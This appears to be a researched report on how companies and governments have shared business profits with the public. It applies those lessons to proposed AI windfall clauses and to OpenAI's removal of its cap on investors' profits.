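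Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman started in 1982, gives all its profits to charity and has donated more than $600 million so far. Newman left the company to his foundation when he died in 2008, and the foundation was nearly forced to sell it. In 2018, months before the deadline to sell, Congress created an exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting shares, did not buy them, and receive all its profits. Newman's relatives cannot work for the company or sit on its board, and they cannot form a majority on the foundation's board.

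The outdoor clothing company Patagonia avoided the rule in another way. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all its nonvoting shares, 98% of the total, to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit that is also allowed to spend money on politics and is not subject to the limit. The voting shares, the other 2%, went to a trust that the family guides. Holdfast had distributed about $71 million by early 2024. Patagonia's managers still decide how much profit to reinvest before paying Holdfast a dividend. Chouinard is still alive, so it is not yet known whether the arrangement will outlast him.

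### Two legal caps on profit

A government can also limit what investors take out of a business. In 2004, the UK Parliament created the community interest company, a business that must serve a community and cannot freely hand its assets to its owners. If such a company has shareholders, it can generally pay private ones no more than 35% of its distributable profits. The rest has to stay in the company or go to the community.

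The company cannot vote to become an ordinary business. It can become a charity or close, but if it closes, any assets left after shareholders recover their original investment must go to another body with the same restrictions. These rules are much stricter than those for American public benefit corporations. A public regulator oversees compliance and can remove directors.

The UK now has more than 30,000 of these companies, so the form has lasted. The government has weakened the cap, though. It originally limited the dividend on each share as well, but raised that limit in 2010 because investors were staying away, and abolished it in 2014. These companies also provide little evidence about sharing large profits, because most are small and have no shareholders.

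New York's Mitchell-Lama program, which began in 1955, is a better test of what happens when a capped business becomes valuable. Developers received cheap public mortgages and large cuts in property tax to build apartments for middle-income families. In return, they accepted limits on rents and, at first, a maximum yearly return of 6% on their own investment. A developer who put in $1 million could take out at most $60,000 a year.

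The state worried that too few developers would join the Mitchell-Lama program, so it soon allowed most owners to leave after 20 years if they paid off the mortgage. That seemed a small concession in the 1950s, but by the 1990s apartments in much of New York City were worth many times what they had cost. Counts differ, but between 30,000 and 40,000 of the city's roughly 140,000 Mitchell-Lama apartments, or about a quarter, have left the program.

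Most of those were rentals, where a single landlord could decide to leave. Far fewer of the cooperatives, in which residents own the building together, have left, even though their members could often have made several hundred thousand dollars each by selling at market prices. Leaving required a vote of two-thirds of the members until 2021, when the state raised the threshold to 80%. The landlords who left broke no promise, because their obligation had ended on terms the state had agreed to. OpenAI set its own profit cap, so it had even more freedom to change the terms.

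### Flu viruses and genetic data

Through its pandemic influenza framework, the World Health Organization has collected money from companies without owning any part of them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu virus because companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 by agreeing to share samples through a network of laboratories, and companies that wanted the samples agreed to give something in return.

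A vaccine maker that receives samples signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it might promise to donate 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic and to reserve another 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also share an annual bill of $28 million, about half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. They have paid more than $300 million since 2012, mostly to help poorer countries detect and prepare for flu.

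The cash part of the bargain has worked, but the payments are small for the drug industry and do not grow with profits. Companies have not yet had to supply vaccine under the deal, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. When one comes, governments may ban vaccine exports until their own citizens have had it, whatever the contracts require. Companies may also need fewer virus samples, since they can now design some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence alone, which anyone can download.

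The Cali Fund, which a United Nations biodiversity conference launched in February 2025, tries to collect money from companies that use genetic sequence data from plants, animals and microbes around the world. These include drug, cosmetics, farming and biotechnology companies, as well as some AI companies. Governments decided that larger companies in these industries should pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half the money is supposed to go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

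Supporters hoped the fund would raise as much as $1 billion a year. The first payment was $1,000, from the start-up TierraViva AI, and the fund had received little or nothing else by late 2025. New funds often start slowly, and some companies were waiting to see whether countries would make payment compulsory. Still, the fund has raised far less than the flu framework. Companies can use genetic databases for free whether or not they contribute, so one that pays gains only goodwill and is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't.

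### Four features and the exceptions

The arrangements that lasted tend to share four features. The assets were transferred early, before most of the gains arrived; the owner or recipient was independent of the company's managers; an outsider could enforce the terms; and leaving the arrangement was difficult. The table compares these features with the results.

| Arrangement | Assets moved early? | Independent owner or recipient? | Outside enforcer | Way out | Result |
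|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg Foundation | Yes | Yes, the Academy elects its board | Danish Business Authority | Three bodies must approve a charter change | Still paying after almost 150 years |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Yes | Yes, but its chair now leads the company's board too | Danish Business Authority | Must keep a majority of votes | Record grants in 2025 |
| Hershey Trust | Yes | Partly | Attorney general and court | Very hard to sell control | School paid for, with repeated disputes |
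| Ford Foundation | Yes | Yes, eventually | Tax authority and attorney general | Free to sell shares | Charity thrives, with no claim on Ford's profits |
| Community interest companies | Locked in from the start | No | Regulator | Cannot become an ordinary company | Lasting, but the government loosened the cap |
| Mitchell-Lama | No | No | State or city housing agency | Usually 20 years and a repaid mortgage | About a quarter of the city's apartments left |
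| WHO flu framework | No | Yes | WHO, by contract | Do without the samples | More than $300 million |
| Cali Fund | No | Yes | None, unless a country legislates | No need to join | $1,000 in its first months |

The difficulty of leaving is the explanation that best fits which arrangements lasted. Mitchell-Lama had a legal cap on profits and public agencies to enforce it, but those agencies could not stop owners from leaving after 20 years. An exit date that matters little when a company signs an agreement can later become its most valuable clause.

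Moving assets early also helped, but Jacobsen and Milton Hershey could do it because each controlled nearly all of his company. A frontier AI company has many outside investors, and its founders can give away only their own shares. The flu framework shows that an arrangement can last without an early transfer if the company keeps needing something. Merck also kept supplying Mectizan without a transfer, though this cost it little.

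The evidence for independent foundation boards is mixed. Thomsen reports that Danish companies did no better, and if anything slightly worse, when outsiders appointed the foundation's board than when the board chose its own successors. But that research measured profit, and a board's independence matters more for deciding who gets the money. The Ford Foundation's trustees were so independent that they sold the company's shares and ignored the family. A donor has to accept that risk if the public is to own the gift.

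An outside enforcer protects only what the terms cover, and may have interests of its own, as Fisher did at Hershey. It also needs some power over the company. The WHO has this power because it holds flu samples that companies need. Governments have similar power over AI companies, which need things such as public land, government contracts and grid connections. A government could require a binding share of profits in exchange for any of these.

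## How would a windfall clause work, and would the company that owed the money pay?

In most profit-sharing arrangements that lasted, assets left the company's hands early. A windfall clause would instead leave everything with the company until it earned extreme profits, then rely on a contract to make it pay. No frontier AI company appears to have signed one, so the evidence consists of arithmetic, a mathematical model and legal argument. A company that had already earned a windfall would have an enormous incentive to deny the debt in court, but would find that hard to do. Its best chance of avoiding payment would be to sell the technology earlier, before anyone could prove what it was worth.

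### The windfall function

O'Keefe and colleagues modeled their windfall function, the schedule of what a company owes, on income tax brackets. The brackets are based on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The table applies their rates to their example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

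| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its own bracket, so the total owed rises gradually. A company whose profit equals 1% of gross world product owes 0.9% of that profit. The share rises to about 10% when profit equals 2% of gross world product, and to about 18% when it equals 10%. An extra dollar of profit always leaves the company better off, so it has no reason to stop growing just below a threshold.

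The 1% rate is close to what American companies donate on average. O'Keefe and colleagues included it to get a company used to paying while the sums were small, and so that the early payments would be evidence that it had meant to bind itself. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. The 50% rate may never apply, because a company with a 20% profit margin would need sales equal to half of world output to reach it.

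O'Keefe and colleagues call this function an illustration and suggest several alternatives. One would base the payments on the company's market value, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. The choice between profit and market value matters for AI companies because they can spend most of their income on computing and report little profit for years while their share price rises sharply.

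O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three models for the distributors that would receive the money: a fund whose expert managers look for the projects that do the most good, a fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, and a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary. If the world has 10 billion people in 2060, an equal split of $488 billion a year would give each person about $49. That would help the poorest people considerably but would make little difference to an American who had lost a job to AI.

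### Where today's companies would stand

O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's 2018 profits at about 0.06% of gross world product. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had passed 0.1%.

The largest technology companies have since reached the first threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, or about 0.14% of that year's gross world product of about $117 trillion. It would have owed around $400 million, or 0.25% of its profit. Apple, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia were close to the threshold or slightly over it. The 20% rate would start only at a yearly profit of about $1.2 trillion, more than seven times what Alphabet earned.

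Anthropic would owe nothing under a windfall clause. Its securities filing in November 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Even if it kept up that revenue for a year and all $68 billion were profit, it would fall well short of the first threshold.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has signed a windfall clause. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026) still describes the Windfall Trust as a proposal by researchers. Anthropic's fund for public causes is the most similar arrangement, because it could receive more shares if the company's valuation reaches certain milestones, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (2026). But Anthropic owns the fund, so no outside distributor has a contract to enforce.

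O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that delay would make signatures harder to get. The expected cost of signing rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so the companies most likely to owe the money have the strongest reason to refuse.

A company that signed alone might also find it harder to raise money, since investors would prefer a competitor that could keep all its profits. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could sell new investors a class of shares whose claim on any windfall comes before the distributor's. That would protect the company's access to capital at the distributor's expense.

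### Is signing cheap?

The main argument for signing is that the promise costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost at $649 million for a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of the windfall. They assumed payments of $488 billion a year, starting in 2060 and continuing forever, and discounted each payment by 10% for every year of waiting.

O'Keefe and colleagues discounted future payments at a slightly higher rate than the 10% they intended. At an interest rate of 10%, $1 invested today grows to $1.10 in a year, so an investor values a payment due in a year by dividing it by 1.1. O'Keefe and colleagues multiplied by 0.9 instead, which is the same as using a rate of about 11.1%. The difference is small for one year but compounds over the 41 years to 2060. Dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than their estimate.

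The assumptions matter far more than the correction. In the next table, the yearly payment and the 10% rate stay the same, and only the chance of a windfall and the start date of payments change.

| Chance of a windfall | Payments start in 41 years | Payments start in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.08 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 20% | $21.6 billion | $414 billion |

O'Keefe and colleagues chose 2060 because AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at all economically relevant tasks by around then. Progress has been much faster than most of those researchers expected. Nobody knows how likely a windfall is for a leading AI company today, or when it would come, but the company's board could hardly defend using the 2019 assumptions. At $414 billion, the promise would cost more than a quarter of Anthropic's value at its IPO, before allowing for inflation since 2010. If the windfall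 lasted only ten years, the promise would still cost about $254 billion.

These larger figures weaken the argument that directors may lawfully sign, because that argument depends on courts judging the promise by its expected cost at signing. Directors can easily defend a $1 billion promise as the price of goodwill, easier hiring and a lower risk of hostile laws. If they knew the expected cost was $414 billion, they would need to point to benefits of a similar size. They might be able to do so if they believed governments would otherwise take more, and directors of a public benefit corporation would have more discretion. But a court would probably examine the decision much more closely.

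O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with better prospects could commit to smaller payments. But cutting the expected cost from $414 billion to $1.08 billion would require cutting the yearly payment from $488 billion to about $1.3 billion, which would defeat the purpose of the clause.

A company that signed while the clause was cheap would have been much safer from shareholder lawsuits. In Delaware, shareholders generally have three years to sue over a breach of directors' duties. That period starts when the company signs, because courts treat later payments as performance of an existing contract, not new wrongs. Delaware courts are also very reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent outsider, such as a charity. A clause signed in 2019 would therefore have been almost impossible to challenge by 2023, but the leading companies have probably missed the chance to sign while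 it was cheap.

### A race with a shared prize

Companies might have another reason to sign, which is that sharing the prize could make AI development less dangerous. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a windfall clause to an older model of a race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly. The race works like this:

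1. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
2. The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.375, there is a 37.5% chance that all goes well and a 62.5% chance of a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.
3. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to a loser depends on "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory seems compared with disaster. At an enmity of 0.8, a rival's safe win is worth only 0.2 to the loser.

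Suppose two companies know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but extra safety slows it down and tempts its rival to overtake by being less safe. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.375, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.075. It would then have at best a 7.5% chance of a prize worth 1, for an expected payoff of 0.075. Losing has the same expected payoff for the rival, a 37.5% chance of an outcome worth 0.2.

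The rival therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but it would gain by overtaking if the leader were any safer. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.8, so the winner's safety is 0.375.

Now suppose both companies have signed a clause that commits the winner to give away half the prize. Bova and colleagues use "donation enmity" to measure how bad a company thinks it is for the money to go to good causes, again compared with disaster. A company with a donation enmity of 0.2 values the donated half at 80% of what it would be worth to the company if it had the money itself, whichever company wins.

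A safe win is now worth 0.9 to the winner, which keeps half the prize and values the donated half at 80%. For the loser, the value of a safe race rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because it much prefers the donations to its rival's profits. The loser therefore has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can be more careful. The gap between winning and losing, as a share of what the winner gets, falls from 0.8 to 0.444. Dividing 0.3 by this new effective enmity gives a safety of 0.675.

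The chance of disaster falls from 62.5% to 32.5%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.61, and the rival's from 0.075 to about 0.34. In this example, a pledge of about 68% of the prize would remove the risk of disaster.

Bova and colleagues find that companies tend to have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. Their version of the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first.

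They also examine whether a company that signed before knowing who was ahead would want to leave once it found that it was leading. They find that in most cases even the leader would rather keep the clause than have none, although it would often prefer a weaker one. But a leader so far ahead that it could win even with full safety precautions would lose money by staying in.

This test covers withdrawal only during the race, while the clause still protects the leader from disaster. In the model, the winner then pays by assumption, although a company that has won safely would have 0.9 if it paid and 1 if it refused. Bova and colleagues say the largest concern for the clause's credibility is doubt about whether companies will honor their commitments. They answer that companies would have a powerful incentive to find a way to bind themselves. Even with that incentive, a reliable contract would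 be hard to write.

Such doubts would reduce safety long before anyone refused to pay. In the example, the winner's safety would be 0.475 if both companies saw only a 50% chance of the donation, and it would be back at 0.375 if neither expected it at all. The clause can therefore make the race safer only if the companies believe the winner will pay.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that sharing the prize reduces the pressure to deploy AI early. That pressure disappears when two rivals split the gains equally. But the paper treats a windfall clause as a guaranteed payoff for the company that comes second. O'Keefe and colleagues would send the money to good causes, so the losing company would benefit only to the extent that it cared about those causes.

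### Ways out of the contract

In 2020 Jan Leike, who later co-led the alignment team that OpenAI dissolved, argued that a windfall could be large enough for a company to get out of any contract to share it. People have to write the clause now, on a small budget, while a future company with trillions of dollars at stake could spend almost anything on looking for a way out. He imagined a clause that took $10 million to draft and covered a windfall of $10 trillion.

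Leike looked for a precedent and found nothing close. In the British "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two activists over leaflets criticizing the company. It reportedly spent several million dollars, while the activists, who largely represented themselves, spent about £30,000 over ten years. They lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that they had not had a fair trial. Even in that case, McDonald's outspent the activists by less than a thousand to one. With O'Keefe and colleagues' figures, the debt each year would be about 49,000 times the same drafting budget.

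One reply to Leike's objection is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and gone through all the evidence, another billion dollars makes little difference, and the result depends mostly on the facts and the judge. The recipient could also hire good lawyers without much money, because they would gladly work for a share of a $488 billion claim. The American states that sued the tobacco industry won $206 billion, and their legal fees exceeded $8 billion. The objection therefore applies more to the drafting than to the trial, because expensive lawyers can find gaps in a contract that its drafters missed.

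O'Keefe and colleagues answer three of the more obvious loopholes.

| What the company might do | Their answer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the profits to a parent, subsidiary or sister company | Bind the parent and count the whole group's profits together | The owners could build up a separate company outside the group |
| Pay out the profits as dividends first | A company can lawfully pay dividends only out of what is left after its debts | This helps only if the clause is legally binding |
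| Sell the technology to a company that has not signed | The sale price counts as profit | The sale may happen before the technology's value is clear |

In a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone probably could not solve the problem of a company intentionally flouting it.

Selling the technology is the most worrying of these moves. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company would be foolish to sell the technology for less than it was worth, and that if the company sold at full value, the distributor would get its share of the price. John Bridge, who studied the clause as a law student, described a sale that would avoid this payment.

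Suppose a company's largest shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. Outsiders know less and value the division at $50 billion. The company sells it at that price to a buyer that hasn't signed a windfall clause, takes payment in the buyer's shares, and distributes them to its own shareholders. If the company has little other profit, the $50 billion falls below the first threshold and it owes nothing. If the windfall then arrives, the company's shareholders receive part of it through their shares in the buyer, and the distributor has no claim on any of it.

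The distributor could sue, but Bridge doubted that an English court would give it much. The usual remedy is damages, which compensate the injured side for its loss. If the loss is a chance of future money, the judge estimates how good the chance was, but ignores "remote speculation". Before a windfall, the claim that one division will soon earn more than 1% of gross world product could easily seem that speculative. The distributor would also have to prove a highly technical case from records the company controlled.

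A court can also order specific performance, which requires the company to do what it promised. English judges have discretion over this remedy and generally refuse it if damages would be adequate, if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with someone who had acted honestly. In Bridge's example, the distributor would therefore have to show that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

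Bridge wrote about English law and wanted an experienced lawyer to check his conclusions, but he expected similar problems in other common-law countries. His objection is much weaker once the windfall arrives. A company that has just reported a $5 trillion profit cannot dismiss that profit as speculation, and the windfall function already fixes the amount due.

The company and the recipient could also agree to drop the clause before it applied. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once restricted Microsoft's rights to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that this restriction no longer existed by April 2026. Two businesses can trade away such a term more freely than a charity can give up money it has a right to. Still, a distributor that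 was short of cash might sell a claim that might never be worth anything for a modest sum today.

### When refusing to pay would be profitable

Even if the drafters closed every loophole, a company that owed $488 billion for the year might refuse to pay. Lawyers call it efficient breach when a company breaks a contract because the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of keeping it.

Paying would cost the company $488 billion for certain, while refusing would cost it, say, $1 billion in legal fees, plus the $488 billion only if someone makes it pay. Refusing therefore costs less on average unless the chance of being made to pay is greater than 1 minus 1/488, or about 99.8%, and no lawsuit is that certain. The threshold is so high because contract law generally compensates the injured side without punishing the other, so a company that fights and loses pays little more than it already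 owed.

However, refusing to pay might also lead employees to leave, customers to go elsewhere, and governments to retaliate. The next table adds the cost of these reactions to the $1 billion in legal fees.

| Reputational and political cost of refusing | Refusing is cheaper unless the chance of having to pay exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| $50 billion | 90% |
| $100 billion | 79% |
| $300 billion | 38% |
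| $488 billion | Refusing is never cheaper |

These figures cover one year's debt, but a company that repudiated the clause for good could escape all later payments too. At a 10% discount rate, a debt of $488 billion a year forever is worth about $5.4 trillion, including the payment due now. Against a debt that size, even $300 billion in other costs would lower the threshold only to about 94%.

Reputation might also matter less after a windfall than before it. A company whose AI did most of its work would worry less about losing staff, and its customers might have no better alternative. The company could also have already benefited from years of goodwill earned by the pledge, and breaking the pledge later would not undo that benefit.

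Politics is probably the stronger restraint, because a company that broke a promise to share its gains would make a special tax, or even nationalization, much easier to justify. In July, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026) reported that President Trump had hinted, with few details, that AI companies might make payments or provide benefits to Americans.

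O'Keefe and colleagues describe how Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, responded to this kind of pressure without a contract requiring it to. The company made huge profits during the development of the atomic bomb and worried about criticism and nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

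However, American politicians might be happy to let a company off its debt to a worldwide trust if they could tax the money for Americans instead. Other countries would object, but they would have less power over the company. O'Keefe and colleagues also admit that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, and that it might bribe or threaten lawmakers, judges or witnesses.

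A settlement seems more likely than full payment or refusal. If both sides thought the distributor had a 70% chance of winning, they would have good reason to settle for about 70% of the debt, or $342 billion. That would be an enormous gift by historical standards, but the pledge would still count as diluted.

### Making the debt harder to escape

The simplest improvement is for the distributor to promise something in return, such as running particular programs or publicizing the company's gifts. That would remove one of the reasons an English court might refuse to order specific performance.

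To deal with skeptical judges, Bridge suggested that a panel of experts, named in advance, could decide how much the distributor had lost. Courts rarely overturn this kind of decision. But the company would presumably insist on some experts who doubted that a windfall was likely, and it would know more about its own technology than any of them.

Specific prohibitions would help prevent a quiet sale. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge's longer study of English law, suggests that the company could be required to give the distributor a day's notice before exchanging rights to its technology for another company's shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the deal. This would be more reliable than a general duty to act in good faith, which English courts have tended to interpret narrowly. It would still not stop a sale at a price that everyone honestly believed was fair.

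To make the legal fight fairer, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could pay the distributor's lawyers and give the distributor access to any AI that could help the company win in court. The access could matter more than the money if AI systems came to do most legal work, but the company would probably resist giving its best system to an opponent.

Bridge also saw a small risk that Britain's competition authority would treat a heavily promoted, industry-wide clause as an unlawful arrangement between competitors, which would make it void. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore advises companies not to advertise that they have signed or encourage others to join. That advice is hard to reconcile with Bova and colleagues' version, in which every competitor must sign before the clause takes effect. A company that followed it would also lose much of the goodwill that makes signing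 worthwhile. Bridge also recommends asking the authority for an opinion beforehand, which seems better than keeping quiet.

Paying in shares would change the company's incentives the most. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor bonds that turn into shares if the company earns a windfall. Bridge thought a court would be more willing to order the company to issue a class of shares that the distributor could not buy elsewhere than to enforce a promise of money. Once it had the shares, the distributor would receive dividends alongside the other owners, and the company would have no separate yearly bill to dispute. Before issuing the shares, the company might need its shareholders to approve a change to its charter.

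Convertible bonds would not stop the sale in Bridge's example, because the company would sell the division before the bonds turned into shares. If the distributor owned ordinary shares from the start, it would receive its part of whatever the other shareholders got, including shares in the buyer. But the company would then give up something valuable on the day it signed, and avoiding that was the main attraction of a windfall clause.

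## What happened to OpenAI's cap on investors' profits?

No frontier AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI once adopted something close to one. From March 2019 it limited what each investor could earn and promised everything above those limits to its nonprofit. It removed the limits in October 2025, before the nonprofit had received any money under this arrangement. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its turn toward profit and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a legal duty.

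### A charity short of money

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders described it as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*). They and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI said it had received only about $130 million of that, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (November 2023).

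In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter accepting a primary duty to humanity. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid concentrating power unduly. The charter specified no sum or percentage, so nobody could have checked whether OpenAI was sharing enough.

By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed a for-profit arm to pay for computing power and researchers. Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts. A year later the remaining founders set up OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money but capped their returns.

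### How the cap worked

OpenAI limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million would keep all of the first $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. TechCrunch used the same $10 million figure when it reported the new structure, and found concern about such a high limit understandable.

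OpenAI said the risk the first investors were taking justified a cap of 100 times their investment, and it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. It also predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. On that view, even payouts at the cap would be a small share of what OpenAI earned, and the nonprofit would own most of the total.

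OpenAI added some protection against its own investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors and employees. Investors also signed papers, with a warning in a large box, accepting that the charter came before their returns.

But the promise had weak points from the start. OpenAI negotiated the limit separately with each investor and did not publish a full list of the limits, so outsiders could not work out when the nonprofit would begin to receive money. According to The Economist, OpenAI could also reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI, which meant the nonprofit might wait decades. OpenAI also said publicly in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes."

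### Lower limits, then rising ones

The limits fell for later investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the multiple in 2021 as "single digits now," according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Press reports in early 2023 put Microsoft's limit at about $92 billion, or seven times the $13 billion it had agreed to invest, and the combined limit for other investors and employees at about $150 billion. In April 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was still telling a Stanford audience that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid its investors and staff, according to Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023).

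Later that year, The Economist reported a change in the other direction, mentioning in a parenthesis that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* also credits this to The Information, a technology news site, and notes that OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged it. The claim therefore depends on two news outlets, and neither The Economist nor the post explains which investors would benefit.

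If the 20% annual increase compounds, the cap doubles about every four years. The investor with $10 million at stake could have kept $1.2 billion in 2025 and $6.2 billion by 2034. No company's value can grow by 20% a year indefinitely, so the longer OpenAI reinvested its profits, the less the nonprofit was likely to get. If the reports were right, OpenAI weakened the pledge two years before removing it.

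The first investors had a practical reason to want a higher limit. Sacra, an investment research firm, calculated that those who invested at a $1 billion valuation had made 86 times their money on paper by the time of a planned share sale at $86 billion. This overstates their gain because it leaves out the stakes OpenAI had issued since 2019, but reaching the cap was clearly no longer a remote possibility. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI reached in November 2026, the same calculation gives 1,250 times. Even if later funding had shrunk the early investors' share by nine-tenths, they would have passed the original limit.

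### Investors who set conditions

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman and told Microsoft only minutes before it told him. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Investors had learned that they could put more than $10 billion into OpenAI and have no say in who ran it.

Investors began to attach conditions to new money. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

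Some newer investors hoped Microsoft would give up part of its claim on OpenAI's future profits, because that claim lowered the value of their own stakes. But around the time of the October round, The Information reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* that Microsoft could veto any change to its profit rights, and that those rights would survive if OpenAI converted to an ordinary company. OpenAI therefore could not simplify its structure without offering Microsoft something it preferred to those rights.

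Under OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would receive some of those shares but give up control. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's unusual structure as an obstacle to raising more money. OpenAI's board pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI.

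The plan met opposition from former employees, Musk, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it was dropping the cap. In *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, The Information reported that OpenAI thought the revised plan would still meet its commitment to two investors, SoftBank and Thrive Capital, and that removing the caps made a stock-market listing possible again. One investor called the revised plan the best outcome available, given the scrutiny and Musk's lawsuit.

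The opposition preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI but not its claim on profits above the cap. Investors were apparently willing to accept a nonprofit board's control as long as their returns were unlimited.

The recapitalization on October 28, 2025, put this into effect. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and warrant in exchange for its claim on the excess. OpenAI emphasizes that all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

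### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI's first argument for the change was about competition. OpenAI said in the announcement, quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025), that the cap made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. If several companies divide the market, none of them is likely to earn the almost unlimited profits that the cap was meant to capture.

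But a cap nobody expects to reach costs investors nothing, so they would have had little reason to fight it. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* makes this point and argues that the structure's complexity probably didn't bother investors more than the caps did. That seems mostly right, although start-up investors depend on a few huge successes to pay for many failures, so they might object to losing even a small chance of one.

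The need for capital is a better argument for removing the cap. OpenAI had raised $13 billion from Microsoft under the old structure, but it wanted far more, and it got more after the cap was gone. Amazon, for example, later said it planned to invest $50 billion. But this explains only why new investors needed better terms. The people who invested in 2019 had already handed over their money, so lifting their limits raised no new capital by itself. OpenAI may have needed their agreement to create a single class of stock, but even then the nonprofit should have charged them for lifting the limits.

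The nonprofit received a 26% stake in exchange for the cap. One advantage of the stake is that the nonprofit benefits from the first dollar of any payout, whereas it was last in line under the old structure. The next table compares the stake with the cap, assuming limits on investors' profits that total $250 billion, close to what the press reported in early 2023. The third column shows the same limits after ten annual increases of 20%. All figures are totals over the company's life, and they leave out the warrant, any limits for investors who joined after 2023, and any later fall in the nonprofit's percentage.

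| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part with limits of $250 billion | With limits raised by 20% for ten years | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,750 billion | $452 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,750 billion | $3,452 billion | $1,300 billion |

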